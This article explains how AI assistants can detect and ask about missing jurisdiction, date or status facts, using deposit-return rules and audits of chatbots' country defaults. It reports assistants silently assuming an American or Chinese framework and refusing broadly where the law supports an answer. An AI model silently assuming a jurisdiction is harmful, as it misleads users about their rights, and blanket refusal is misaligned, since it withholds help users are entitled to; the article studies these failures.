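# Teaching AI assistants to ask clarifying questions when the right answer depends on jurisdiction

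## Questions whose answer depends on place, date and status

Many everyday questions about rent, tax, work, benefits, medicine and voting have no single correct answer. For example, a tenant might ask, "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" The time limit varies by country or state, legislatures change it, and two tenants on the same street may come under different rules. People put such questions to AI assistants, programs like ChatGPT or Claude that run on a language model (a system trained on a very large body of text to write replies), and often leave out the facts that determine the answer. The assistant could ask for those facts, but *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) found that it often picks a country instead.

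### One question in four places

California landlords have 21 days after a tenant moves out to return the deposit, or what is left of it with an itemised statement of the deductions, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. The New York statute, on the State Senate's page *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*, allows 14 days for most homes. That limit dates from 2019, according to the lawyer Eileen O'Toole (2025) in *Security Deposit Return Requirements Expanded to Cover Rent-Regulated Tenants*. The Texas Legislature's *Property Code* gives landlords 30 days after the tenant surrenders the home, but they need not pay until the tenant has supplied a forwarding address in writing. The UK government's guidance page *Tenancy deposit protection* gives 10 days for England.

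| Place | Limit | The clock starts when | Date of the rule or text | Official page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 21 days | the tenant moves out | undated guide | California Courts |
| New York (most homes) | 14 days | the tenant vacates | rule in force since 2019 | New York State Senate |
| Texas (homes) | 30 days | the tenant surrenders the home | section in this form since 1 January 1996 | Texas Legislature |
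| England | 10 days | landlord and tenant agree the amount | page as of 15 July 2026 | *Tenancy deposit protection* |

Unlike the other three deadlines, the English one starts only when the landlord and tenant agree on a sum, so it may not be the strictest of the four, although 10 days looks that way. A tenant in Leeds who is still arguing about a stain on the carpet has no deadline to enforce yet. A correct answer therefore has to include when the deadline starts as well as how long it is.

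The jurisdiction is the country, state, county or other authority whose rules apply. Status is a fact about the person that changes which rule applies, such as age, immigration status, type of tenancy, or being an employee rather than a contractor. A deciding fact is a missing fact about place, date or status that would change the correct answer. An underspecified question leaves out at least one deciding fact. The bare deposit question is underspecified. Adding the city, as in "How long does my landlord in San Diego have to return the deposit on my flat?", fixes this, at least for the deadline.

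### Place, date and status

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a work on testing language models in many languages, classes a question as "region-conditional" if someone could plausibly ask it in several regions and get different correct answers because local rules differ. Questions about legal ages, tax thresholds, prescription rules and speed limits are region-conditional. A question about the capital of France is not, because although it concerns a particular place, its answer is the same wherever it is asked. A question that names its country still counts as region-conditional, so one must still check whether the user has given the place on which the answer depends.

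A user's location and language can both suggest the wrong jurisdiction. Someone who has just left a flat in Houston may be in Leeds, asking in Spanish about their deposit. Their phone's location points to England and their language perhaps to Spain or Mexico, but Texas law still governs the deposit. Wang and Suresh stress that immigrants, international students and people in diaspora communities often write in the language they find most comfortable, regardless of which country's rules they need. They also cite a report of accountants correcting AI-generated advice that had applied US tax rules to Canadians.

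The place where something happens does not always determine which law applies. An American who mails a ballot from Berlin, for example, is subject to the voting rules of the US state where they last lived. A single place also falls under several authorities at once, so a checklist for law librarians from EveryLibrary, a library advocacy group, includes asking whether the reader needs federal, state, local or international law.

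The usual mistake with dates is to apply current law to an earlier event. New York's 14-day rule used to leave out rent-stabilised homes, where state law limits rent increases. The governor signed an extension to cover them on 16 October 2025, and the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2025) lists it as effective from 15 November. The New York State Senate's *Deposits made by tenants of rent stabilized dwelling units* (2025) now shows the same 14 days for these tenants. An assistant that knew all this could still mislead somebody, because the last clause of the amending law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general obligations law* (2025), limits the change to leases and renewals "entered into on or after such date". Suppose a tenant signed a two-year rent-stabilised lease in March 2025 and moves out in December 2026. Under that clause's wording, the old version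 of the section applies, and it set no number of days. The answer therefore depends on the date of the lease, which the tenant is unlikely to mention without being asked.

England made a similar change to its eviction rules in 2026. Chorley Council's page for tenants, *Renters' Rights Act 2025*, explains that landlords can no longer give a section 21 notice (one that requires no reason) after 1 May 2026. A valid notice given before that day remained in force until it expired or until 31 July, whichever came first, or until any court proceedings for possession had finished. So in June 2026, two neighbours could ask whether their landlord could evict them without a reason and need different answers, depending on when each had received a notice.

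The same reform replaced assured shorthold tenancies with assured periodic tenancies as the standard tenancy on 1 May. An older copy of *Tenancy deposit protection* still refers to assured shorthold tenancies. The older and current copies give the same 10 days, so a model that had learned from the older one would get the deadline right but might ask the tenant about a kind of tenancy that no longer exists.

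Status can change the deadline for returning a deposit or how much of it the landlord may keep. Texas gives the landlord of a home 30 days to return it, but *H.B. No. 3190*, a 2003 act of the Texas Legislature, gives the landlord of a shop or office 60. In California a landlord may normally keep part of the deposit for unpaid rent. The landlord may not keep any for rent after the lease ended if the tenant gave the required written notice of leaving early because of recent violence against someone in the home.

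Loose terms also tend to obscure a tenant's status. The New York State Assembly list describes the 2025 change as protection for "rent-regulated tenants", and O'Toole writes that it benefits both rent-controlled and rent-stabilised tenants. But the new section covers only the rent-stabilisation laws, and the 14-day rule for other homes excludes those under the separate rent-control laws, so on the text alone a rent-controlled tenant seems to be covered by neither. If an assistant asked "Is your flat rent-regulated?", both groups would answer yes, and the assistant still wouldn't know which rules applied.

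Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define missing facts mathematically in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* A problem has variables, constraints that relate them, some given values, and a target variable *Y*. It is underspecified if the constraints and given values leave more than one possible value of *Y*. A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would determine *Y*, whatever those values are, and *k* is the size of the smallest sufficient set.

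For the deposit question, *Y* is the time limit and the statutes are the constraints. If we consider only homes in the four places above and the complications described so far, the smallest sufficient set contains the place, the type of tenancy and the date of the lease, so *k* = 3. But *k* is a worst case, not the number of questions to ask everybody. Only rent-stabilised tenants in New York need to give all three facts. For a tenant in California, the state alone determines the deadline.

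### Four ways to respond

An assistant that receives the bare deposit question can do one of four things.

- Silent assumption: "Your landlord has 21 days to return it." The assistant has answered for California without saying so, and a Texan has no way to tell.
- Stated assumption: "If you rented a home in California, your landlord has 21 days from the day you moved out."
- Conditional answer: "It's 21 days after you move out in California, 30 in Texas and 14 for most homes in New York. In England it's 10 days from when you and your landlord agree the amount."
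- Clarifying question: "Where is the home you rented?"

An assistant should not silently assume a jurisdiction. Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant with no reliable sign of the jurisdiction either ask or state the scope of its answer. A conditional answer also makes its scope clear. Which of these three options is best depends on the case.

An assistant can also give information and ask a question in the same response. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes grading legal answers on six acts (answer, narrow, ask, warn, abstain, correct a false premise) and allows one response to contain several. In this example, all three American states generally require the landlord to itemise what he keeps, so an assistant talking to an American tenant could explain this and then ask which state.

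A blanket refusal also avoids false statements, but it is a poor substitute for an answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three candidate responses to each of six legal test questions: a default rule with a real source, a broad refusal, and a narrower answer that stated its conditions and asked for missing facts where necessary. They marked down the refusals for withholding information that the law supported. Because they wrote the responses themselves, and only 18 of them, the exercise tests the grading scheme and doesn't show how often real assistants refuse.

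### Ambiguous words and gaps in knowledge

In England, the word "deposit" can mean a holding deposit, which reserves a property before anyone signs an agreement, or the tenancy deposit that follows. An assistant might reasonably ask which one the user means, but that is a question about meaning. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out long tasks, calls a request ambiguous if it has several valid readings, each with its own complete answer, and underspecified if it lacks information needed to complete it. The deposit question doesn't fit the definition of underspecified exactly, since a conditional answer can help a user who never names a place. The distinction is still useful, because users know what they meant but may not know that the date of their lease matters.

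*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts ambiguous words and references as one type of underspecification, whereas Huang and colleagues treat ambiguity and underspecification as separate. The narrower sense, which excludes ambiguity, is the one that matters for place, date and status.

Not knowing the law is a separate fault. *Place Matters* (2025) compared legal errors for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and its prompts always named the city. When a model gets such a prompt wrong, a clarifying question would not have helped, because the prompt already gave the place. A model may also know all four deposit rules and still give a Texan the Californian one.

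In an in-between case, the user supplies the relevant fact but the model fails to apply it. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An answer could accurately cite an existing 30-day rule and still be wrong, because the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party, and the user had named the agency. Anyone who judges an assistant needs to distinguish this fault from failing to ask for a missing fact, since training it to ask more questions fixes only the failure to ask.

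### How developers change a model's behaviour

Developers usually take a model that has learned to continue text and train it to behave as an assistant. In preference training, people or another model compare two responses to the same message and mark the better one, and training makes responses like it more likely. The judges' choices depend heavily on what they know. A judge in Los Angeles who compares "21 days" with "Where is the home?" may well prefer the first, because it is correct for Los Angeles.

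Reinforcement learning scores what a model does and strengthens the behavior that led to a high score. If the score depends only on whether the first reply contains the right answer, a clarifying question always scores zero and the model learns to guess. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) argues for training that rewards asking questions and admitting that information is missing, as well as accuracy.

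Another way is to score the whole conversation. Suppose a correct final answer adds 1 point and each question subtracts 0.1. A model that guesses the jurisdiction correctly with probability *p* scores *p* on average by guessing, and 0.9 by asking once (if the reply always leads to a correct answer), so it should ask whenever *p* is below 0.9. If there is no penalty for questions, nothing discourages over-asking, which means asking when the reply could not change the answer or when the user has already given the fact.

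Training on whole conversations requires someone to answer the assistant's questions thousands of times. Developers commonly use a simulated user, a second language model given a private profile ("rented a home in Texas, moved out on 3 November") and instructed to reveal those facts when asked. This is inexpensive, but it makes failed conversations harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues point out that the fault may lie in the assistant's question or in an unhelpful reply from the simulated user. For several of their tasks, they used a simple algorithm that returns the value of whichever variable the model asks about.

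### The order of the work

To teach an assistant to ask clarifying questions, a team starts by auditing what the assistant does now when the place is missing. The team then works on recognition, which means noticing that the answer varies and identifying the fact that decides it. Deciding whether to ask is a separate step because, as *Knowing but Not Showing* found, models that can recognise an incomplete question often answer it anyway. The next step is wording the question. Librarians have long experience of this from the reference interview, the conversation in which they find out what a reader needs before they search. The assistant must then use the reply, which includes applying the right rule and remembering the fact later in the conversation. The team needs to settle all of this before it builds training examples, since each example has to show a good question and a correct use of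 the answer. It then trains the assistant and tests it on some questions that call for clarification and others that it should simply answer.

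## Auditing what an assistant does when the place is missing

Before a team changes an assistant, it should measure how often the assistant picks a country for a user who hasn't named one, which country it picks, and how often it asks. Wang and Suresh measured the first two for seven models, and their method is simple enough to copy. They didn't count clarifying questions, but a team can do so by also recording whether each response asks one.

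### Sixty prompts without a country

Wang and Suresh listed topics such as tax, working hours, benefits, healthcare and criminal investigations. They rewrote each topic as a short noun phrase and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and any institutional terms specific to one place. This left 60 prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". A bilingual researcher wrote each one in English and Chinese and checked that the two versions meant the same thing.

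Four of the models came from US developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model received all 60 prompts in both languages under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt, the instructions a model gets before the user's message. The conditions were: no system prompt, a system prompt telling the model that it was a helpful assistant and should answer directly and concisely, and a system prompt telling it to give only one answer. This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 responses.

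A bilingual annotator read and labelled every response without seeing which model wrote it. "US", "China" and "Other" are for responses that rely on a single country's framework, either by naming the country or by mentioning something like the IRS, the American tax agency. "Multiple" is for responses that name at least two countries and commit to none, and "Generic" is for general principles. Refusals and off-topic responses get "None". Wang and Suresh used a person because a language model acting as judge might have its own country defaults. A second person relabelled 150 responses and agreed with the first on 125 of them (83%), so small differences between models don't mean much.

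### Which country the models assumed

With no system prompt, the labels came out as follows, in per cent of responses.

| Models from | Prompt in | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| US | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| China | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| China | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |

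In English, most responses compared countries or stayed general. In Chinese, about half settled on China.

The instruction to give only one answer raised the share of single-country responses from 37.1% to 75.6% for the US-developed models and from 44.4% to 71.7% for the China-developed ones. Almost all of the rise came from the English prompts. Across the seven models combined, single-country responses rose from 28% to 91% in English but only from 52% to 57% in Chinese, where many responses stayed generic despite the instruction. With the instruction, 74.5% of English responses used a US framework, up from 24% with no system prompt, and 53.3% of Chinese responses used a China framework, up from 51%.

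The 74.5% reflects which country a model picks under an instruction that rules out comparisons and probably discourages clarifying questions, so it should not be quoted as the rate at which chatbots normally assume the US. Still, an operator who writes a similar instruction to keep replies short may be causing the assistant to assume a country. The milder instruction to answer directly and concisely had no such effect, with single-country responses at 38.3% for the US-developed models and 34.7% for the others.

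### The language gap

To put a number on the effect of language, Wang and Suresh define two gaps. The China gap is the share of responses using a China framework when the prompt is in Chinese, minus the same share when the prompt is in English:

China gap = *p*(China framework | Chinese prompt) − *p*(China framework | English prompt)

The US gap is the share using a US framework in English minus the share using one in Chinese. For the US-developed models with no system prompt, the China gap in the table is 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 percentage points.

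They also recomputed each gap on 5,000 random resamples of the models and prompts to see how much it depends on which ones they chose. The 95% interval for this gap is very wide, from 17.1 to 65.0 points, presumably because the group has only four models. The direction is much more certain than the size, since Chinese prompts made a China framework more likely and English prompts made a US framework more likely in all seven models and all three conditions.

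The gap is not an error rate, because most people who write to an assistant in Chinese may well live in China, and for them the default is right. A gap of zero doesn't prove good behaviour either, since an assistant that answered every question for the United States, whatever the language, would score zero on both measures. Anyone who reports the gap should therefore include the raw shares.

### Weaknesses of the prompts

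Wang and Suresh say that the prompts are diagnostic probes, not a sample of real queries. Hardly anyone who needs help types "Public procurement oversight mechanisms", which reads like the title of an encyclopaedia entry, and a general overview is a sensible reply to it. A question like "How much notice does my boss have to give me?" needs a number as its answer, so it might draw more single-country answers or more clarifying questions.

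The edited prompts also kept some clues to place. The English prompts mention "labor protections" and "labor unions", in American spelling. The Chinese ones use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one names *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), a procedure in mainland law. Part of the gap could come from these details. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that the two sets are worded differently and don't claim that language alone causes the difference. A team that copies the method could run a second version with "labour" and traditional characters to see whether the shares change.

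The audit covered only English and Chinese, so we can't tell from it what happens in a language that many countries share, such as Spanish. It also involved no users, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong country, trust the answer or lose money because of it. A country is also often too coarse a label, because a response that gives a Texan the Californian deposit deadline would count as "US", the same as a correct one.

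### Earlier and newer audits

Even before chatbots, question-answering systems assumed a place when the question left it out. *SituatedQA* (2021) tested systems that look up answers in a collection of documents and found that they mostly answered such questions as if the person asking were in the United States or India.

*ChatGPT, I Have a Legal Question?*, by Ryan and Hardie, two law lecturers at the Open University in Britain, reports a 2023 test of ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard. They wrote six questions in ordinary language, based on queries to their free advice clinic. One came from a woman who had lost her job because she was pregnant. Of the 24 first answers, 42% were too generic to be useful, 25% were wrong in law, 21% referred to the wrong jurisdiction, and 13% were correct. Bing told the pregnant woman to speak to an "attorney". A British lawyer would have recognised the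 word as a sign of American law, but she might not have. *We asked ChatGPT for legal advice*, their summary for the public, warns that the chatbots often didn't disclose that an answer was based on American law.

Ryan and Hardie report that chatbots defaulted to American law for about half of the queries in May 2023 and did so less often in October. The drop could reflect better chatbots or different questions, since the lecturers asked three of their six questions in May and the other three in October. One of the October questions also mentioned a payment of "£500", which indicates the country. An audit that tracks an assistant over time has to repeat the same questions.

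They also noticed that ChatGPT 4 described its answer about divorce as the law of the UK, although Scotland has its own divorce law. Labelling answers by country would miss this mistake.

The largest of the newer audits, *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), put 44 natural questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?", to 32 models in 12 languages and compared the responses with the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country. In the languages other than English, 50% of responses on average included the American answer. That answer is sometimes correct elsewhere too. Indonesia, for example, has the same drinking age as the US. The researchers therefore calculated how often the American answer would be correct for the countries where people speak each language, which was 26%, and took the difference of 24 points as the bias.

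In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one, which is more clutter than error. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. In a further 8.7%, the question was in a language shared by several countries, and the model chose the option that matched the American answer. For example, it gave 911 as the emergency number to someone writing in Spanish, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain. Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that within a language, models' answers were skewed toward countries with more speakers. In Spanish, answers for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the US were overrepresented, while those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador were underrepresented. So even a model with no American bias can give someone in Honduras the wrong country's rules.

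In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) tried to separate the effects of language and place. Wong described one patient's headaches, nausea and blurred vision to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times each. The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in all six, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Wong had the model translate the Japanese text into English first, the rate was 36.7%, so the difference wasn't due to the model misunderstanding the Japanese. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in Tokyo cut the English rate to 6.7%.

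Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical customs. If that were the whole explanation, naming the country should have made the answers agree across languages.

With the patient placed in the United States, the emergency-room rate ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese, so language had some effect of its own. The study covers only one model and one set of symptoms. The sample of 30 runs is also small, so a result of 9 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from 17% to 48%. The controls are still worth copying, which means running each question without a place, with a place, and in translation.

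### Why a model defaults to one country

Nobody has proved where these defaults come from. Wang and Suresh suggest that web text is one source. English pages about income tax or labour unions often concern American institutions, so a model trained on them would learn to continue such text with American details, and Chinese pages would do the same for China. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted American and British variants of the same words in six collections of training text and found that the American forms were more common in every one. This provides some indirect support, but it is evidence about spelling and vocabulary, and a page in American spelling may describe Canadian law or no law at all.

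Rater feedback is another possible cause, because American raters may prefer answers that are right for America. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms were more common in all 21 datasets they checked from later stages of training, including datasets of human preferences, though again this concerns dialect. Mor-Lan and colleagues came closer to testing the explanation by comparing models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The American bias was higher afterwards, but the tuned models also listed more answers per question, and the bias rose closely with the length of the lists (a correlation of 0.95). So the tuning may have taught models to offer several countries' answers, with the US the one most often added, which is different from raters preferring American law.

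The third candidate is hidden localisation, meaning instructions or location data that a provider adds without the user seeing them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and the two Qwen models showed the same pattern when Wang and Suresh ran them on their own machines, where no provider could add anything. Hidden localisation can still spoil an audit of a finished product. A tester in London may get British answers because the product has access to her location, so she should record her location, her account settings and whether the assistant can draw on earlier conversations.

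### Counting clarifying questions

Wang and Suresh have no label for a response that asks for the user's location. With no system prompt, the other five labels add up to 100%, so any response that only asked a question must have received one of them, most likely "Generic". A response that explained the American rule and then asked where the user lived would count as "US". So would a response that opened with "In the United States", so the labels don't distinguish stated assumptions from unstated ones.

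Mor-Lan and colleagues also don't separate clarifying questions from other replies that give no answer. Their judge, a language model, found that 18.2% of responses contained none of the answers in the key. That group would include refusals, vague replies and replies that only asked a clarifying question, so at most about 18% of responses did only that, and the true figure may be far lower.

The remedy is to keep the country label and add separate yes-or-no marks. The judge in *Knowing but Not Showing* already marks separately whether a response answers and whether it asks a clarifying question. When the answer depends on place, it is useful to add a third mark for whether the response says which places its answer covers. Here is how some replies to the deposit question would be marked when the user doesn't name a place.

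| Reply | Country label | Answers | States scope | Asks for place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your landlord has 21 days." | US, if the annotator recognises the number | yes | no | no |
| "In California, it's 21 days." | US | yes | yes | no |
| "It's 21 days in California and 10 in England." | Multiple | yes | yes | no |
| "Where is the home?" | none | no | no | yes |
| "American landlords usually have to itemise deductions. Which state are you in?" | US | yes | yes | yes |

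The rate of silent assumption is then the share of responses that answer for one place without naming the place or asking about it. The annotator needs a key of correct answers like the one Mor-Lan and colleagues used. The answer "21 days" in the first row includes no country, law or agency, so an annotator who didn't know the Californian rule would probably mark the response as generic.

The annotator also needs a rule for what counts as asking. "Would you like more detail?" shouldn't count, because the user's reply can't settle which law applies. "Tell me your state and I can be more specific" should count, even without a question mark. Taranukhin and Shwartz give an example of a response that deserves two marks for asking. In it, the assistant offers to explain the usual steps to a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating, and asks for both the location and the date the tenant gave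 notice before stating a deadline.

### Missing dates and missing status

To audit how an assistant handles a missing date, the team keeps the place in the question and removes the date. *norregel* (2026) tests models on Norwegian tax rates and other legal values that change over time. Its labels suit this audit because they distinguish the value in force on a given date from one that applied earlier and one that never applied. Its questions state the date, so an auditor would have to remove it.

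One test question is "How long does my landlord have to return the deposit on my rent-stabilised flat in Queens?" An answer of 14 days applies the current version of the New York section, and an answer that there is no fixed number of days applies the older one. An answer of 21 days matches neither. The auditor also records whether the assistant asked when the lease began. The auditor should then repeat the question with the lease date included, because without it a model that has never learned the new rule would give the same answer as one that assumes an old lease.

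Auditors can test for a missing status in much the same way. "How long does a landlord in Houston have to return a deposit?" doesn't specify whether the tenant rented a home or a shop, and the limit is longer for a shop. The label records which kind of tenancy the response assumed, and the extra marks record whether the response stated that assumption or asked about the tenancy. The auditor also has to remove clues such as "my flat", which reveal the status.

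Checking whether the advice suited the user isn't enough, because advice can suit users even when the assistant has no information about them. *LUCid* (2026), which tests how well assistants adapt to what they are told about a person, also tested four models without any information about the user. Their responses suited the user's location only 10% of the time, against 99.7% when the models were told it, and they mostly assumed an American or Western setting instead of asking. Without any information, responses still suited the user's medical condition 74% of the time. The models hadn't found out what the condition was, but cautious general advice is safe for many patients, whereas a similar answer about a deposit doesn't tell the tenant the deadline.

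## Recognising that the answer varies and which fact decides it

To stop guessing the user's country, an assistant must first notice that a fact is missing and then work out which one. This is hard because underspecified questions often look complete, as "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" does. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) makes detecting ambiguity the first of three tasks, followed by writing the clarifying question and using the reply to answer the original one.

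Researchers have tried several ways to detect when a question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. A system can answer the question for different places and compare the results, measure how much its own answers disagree, list the conditions in the relevant rule, look for conflicts among official sources, or ask a model whether the question is complete. These methods differ in the resources they need and in what they miss.

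### Answering for several places, dates and statuses

The most direct test follows from the definitions in *SituatedQA*. A context has a type, either time or place, and a value, such as 2017 or Tokyo. A question depends on place if there are two places where its correct answers differ. Dependence on time works the same way.

If the question is how long a landlord has to return a security deposit, the system adds "in California" and gets 21 days, then adds "in Texas" and gets 30. Those two results are enough to show that the answer depends on place. Showing that place doesn't matter takes much longer, because the system has to try every place.

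SituatedQA's definition needs two changes for legal questions. It uses the place where the person asks the question, but for a question about a rental deposit, the system should vary the location of the home. It also leaves out status, which a system can vary in the same way. In Texas, for example, changing "home" to "shop" changes the deadline for returning the deposit from 30 days to 60.

SituatedQA varied time and place separately for simplicity. With legal rules, this can miss facts that matter only in combination, as these deadlines for homes in New York show.

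| Type of tenancy | Lease signed March 2025 | Lease signed January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unregulated | 14 days | 14 days |
| Rent-stabilised | no set number of days | 14 days |

Suppose a system starts with an unregulated home and a lease from January 2026. If it changes only the type of tenancy or only the date, the answer is still 14 days. It would wrongly classify both facts as irrelevant, because a rent-stabilised tenant with the older lease has no fixed deadline.

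To catch this, the system has to try combinations of facts, and their number grows quickly. Fifty states, two types of tenancy and two lease dates make 200 combinations. That is too many to try during a live conversation, but a team could run them once for each common question and store the facts that decide the answer.

SituatedQA took its questions from four existing English collections. Few of those questions depended on place, because earlier annotators had often rejected such questions as ambiguous. SituatedQA therefore created more by using software to remove place names along with their prepositions, or to replace a name with "we" if it was the subject of the sentence. One question was "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?", and the answer is 1st in Tokyo and 3rd in Shanghai. Three people judged each question, and it counted as dependent if at least two said so. Other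 workers then found the answers for further places, or the current and previous answers with the dates when they changed. In Natural Questions, a large set of real search queries, about 16.5% of questions depended on time or place.

Comparing answers only works if the answers are right. In the researchers' tests, adding the place to the question raised accuracy from 6.1% to 25.0% for a system that searched Wikipedia, and from 7.1% to 14.5% for one that answered from memory. The system without search got only 9.2% right for less common places. Models have improved a great deal since 2021, but they still have this weakness. If a model wrongly gives the American answer for Honduras, the comparison misses the difference between the two countries. If it invents a figure, the comparison may show a difference that doesn't exist.

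The system also has to recognise the same answer in different words. SituatedQA reports that its authors scored only 34% on a sample of the place questions, partly because exact-match scoring treated "July 5, 1945" and "5 July 1945" as different answers. A deposit checker with this flaw would count "21 days" and "three weeks" as a disagreement.

### Measuring disagreement

A simpler method leaves the question as it is and asks the model to answer it several times. The answers can vary because a language model picks its words partly at random, and disagreement among them may mean that a fact is missing. The usual measure is entropy:

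*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of samples that give answer *i*. Suppose ten samples contain "21 days" five times, "30 days" three times and "14 days" twice. Then *H* = 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits. If all ten agree, *H* = 0. The team chooses a threshold and treats any question with *H* above it as underspecified.

A model that always assumes California will answer "21 days" all ten times, so its entropy is 0 and the question is classed as complete. Entropy falls as a model's default gets stronger. It can detect models that switch between jurisdictions, but it misses those that consistently assume the same one, which are the most likely to mislead a user in Texas.

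Entropy also produces false positives. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, point out that "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered correctly with Rome, Italy or Europe. A model that doesn't know the answer may also give several wrong ones, and no fact from the user would help with that.

Lee and colleagues compared detectors on factual questions, using the language model Qwen2.5-14B. They scored each detector with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the detector finds most questions of a given kind and rarely mislabels others as that kind.

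| Detector | F1 for ambiguous questions | F1 for unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 49.7 | 2.4 |
| Prompt with instructions about ambiguity | 45.3 | 69.2 |
| APA, an earlier trained detector | 50.9 | 64.1 |
| ARCHIVE, their own detector | 61.3 | 85.7 |

A program that called every question ambiguous would score 49.7 and 0, so entropy was hardly better than that.

ARCHIVE treats a question as ambiguous only if its correct answers can't all be true under a single reading. After screening out fragments such as "what is the", it uses a model to produce ten candidate answers. A second model labels whether each answer implies, contradicts or is neutral towards each of the others, and a small classifier uses the resulting grid to decide whether the question is ambiguous. An invented answer tends to contradict all the others, which fills one row and one column with contradictions,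 whereas real ambiguity spreads them across the grid. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the classifier to ignore contradictions confined to a single answer.

This classifier could misjudge legal exceptions. If nine candidates give 14 days for New York and one gives no fixed limit because of an older lease, the tenth looks made up, even though it reveals a fact that decides the answer. The system would also have to remove place names before comparing deadlines, because "California landlords have 21 days" and "Texas landlords have 30 days" are both true and don't contradict each other. Lee and colleagues excluded questions whose answers change over time or depend on the user, so their scores don't show how well ARCHIVE would detect a missing date or status. Their data might not even include a question about "my landlord".

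Even a reliable measure of disagreement wouldn't tell the assistant what to ask. One solution is to sample readings of the question before sampling answers. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) sets systems the task of finding every plausible answer and rewriting the question to fit each one. If one rewrite contains "in Texas" and another "in California", the missing fact is the state. This also helps when a model has a strong default answer, because it has to look for alternatives. If it produces one rewrite each for California, Texas, New York and England, with four different answers, the entropy of those answers is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, even if the model's ten direct answers were all 21 days.

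Min and colleagues found that more than half of the questions in a collection of search queries were ambiguous. SituatedQA argues that human labels of ambiguity still undercount missing dates and places, because people don't always regard a question as ambiguous if it has only one answer in their own place and time. An annotator in Los Angeles may see nothing missing from the deposit question. Teams that use human annotators should therefore choose them from several jurisdictions or show them the competing answers.

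### Reading the rule

If the system has the text of a rule, it can list the conditions, mark those the user has settled and ask about the rest. *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) introduced this task with the ShARC dataset. Each example gives the system a question, a passage of rule text, a description of the user's circumstances (which may be empty) and any earlier questions and replies. The system must answer yes or no, reply that the passage is irrelevant, or ask another question. The 948 passages come mainly from government websites in Britain, the United States and Australia.

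One passage from 2018 covers Child Tax Credit, a British benefit. It is no guide to current law, but its structure is typical. People who had moved to the UK on or after 1 July 2014 and had no job needed to live there for three months before they could claim, unless one of four exceptions applied. Suppose a user wrote at the time, "I moved to Leeds from Spain two months ago and haven't found work. Do I have to wait before I can claim?"

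| | Condition | What the user has told the assistant | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | moved on or after 1 July 2014 | moved two months ago | met |
| B | has no job | hasn't found work | met |
| C | has a family member who works or is self-employed | nothing | open |
| D | is Croatian with a certificate to work, or is related to someone who is | came from Spain | open |
| E | is a refugee | nothing | open |
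| F | has discretionary leave to enter or stay and can get benefits | nothing | open |

The waiting period applies if A and B are true and C, D, E and F are all false. This user meets A and B, so her answer depends on the four exceptions, C to F. If any of them is true, she doesn't have to wait, so the system must rule out all four before telling her that she does. If she had mentioned a job, B would be false and the system wouldn't need to check the exceptions. D is still unknown because someone who moved from Spain may still be Croatian.

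In *E3*, Zhong and Zettlemoyer (2019) trained a model to do these steps together. It extracts the conditions, checks which ones the conversation has settled and edits the others into questions. *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025) applied prompted large language models to ShARC.

A system can easily misread how a rule's conditions combine. In a sample of 100 ShARC questions, Saeidi and colleagues found that 13% had no wording to show whether the user must meet all the conditions or just one. Their example is a maternity leave rule with two bullet points, one on being an employee and one on giving the correct notice. A person knows that both are required, but a system that read them as alternatives would stop asking after the first yes.

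Working out what the user has already said is also difficult. In another sample, 51% of the descriptions required some inference. "My girlfriend is having a baby by her ex" answers the question "Are you the baby's father?" without using any of its important words except "baby". The best complete system in 2018 chose the right type of response 62% of the time.

Good follow-up questions can help users a lot. Saeidi and colleagues gave each of 100 cases to five workers. Workers who only answered follow-up questions reached the right conclusion 93% of the time, compared with 68% for those who read the rule themselves, and took about half as long. The questions came from the dataset's own correct answers, so the result shows what a system could achieve if it always asked the right questions.

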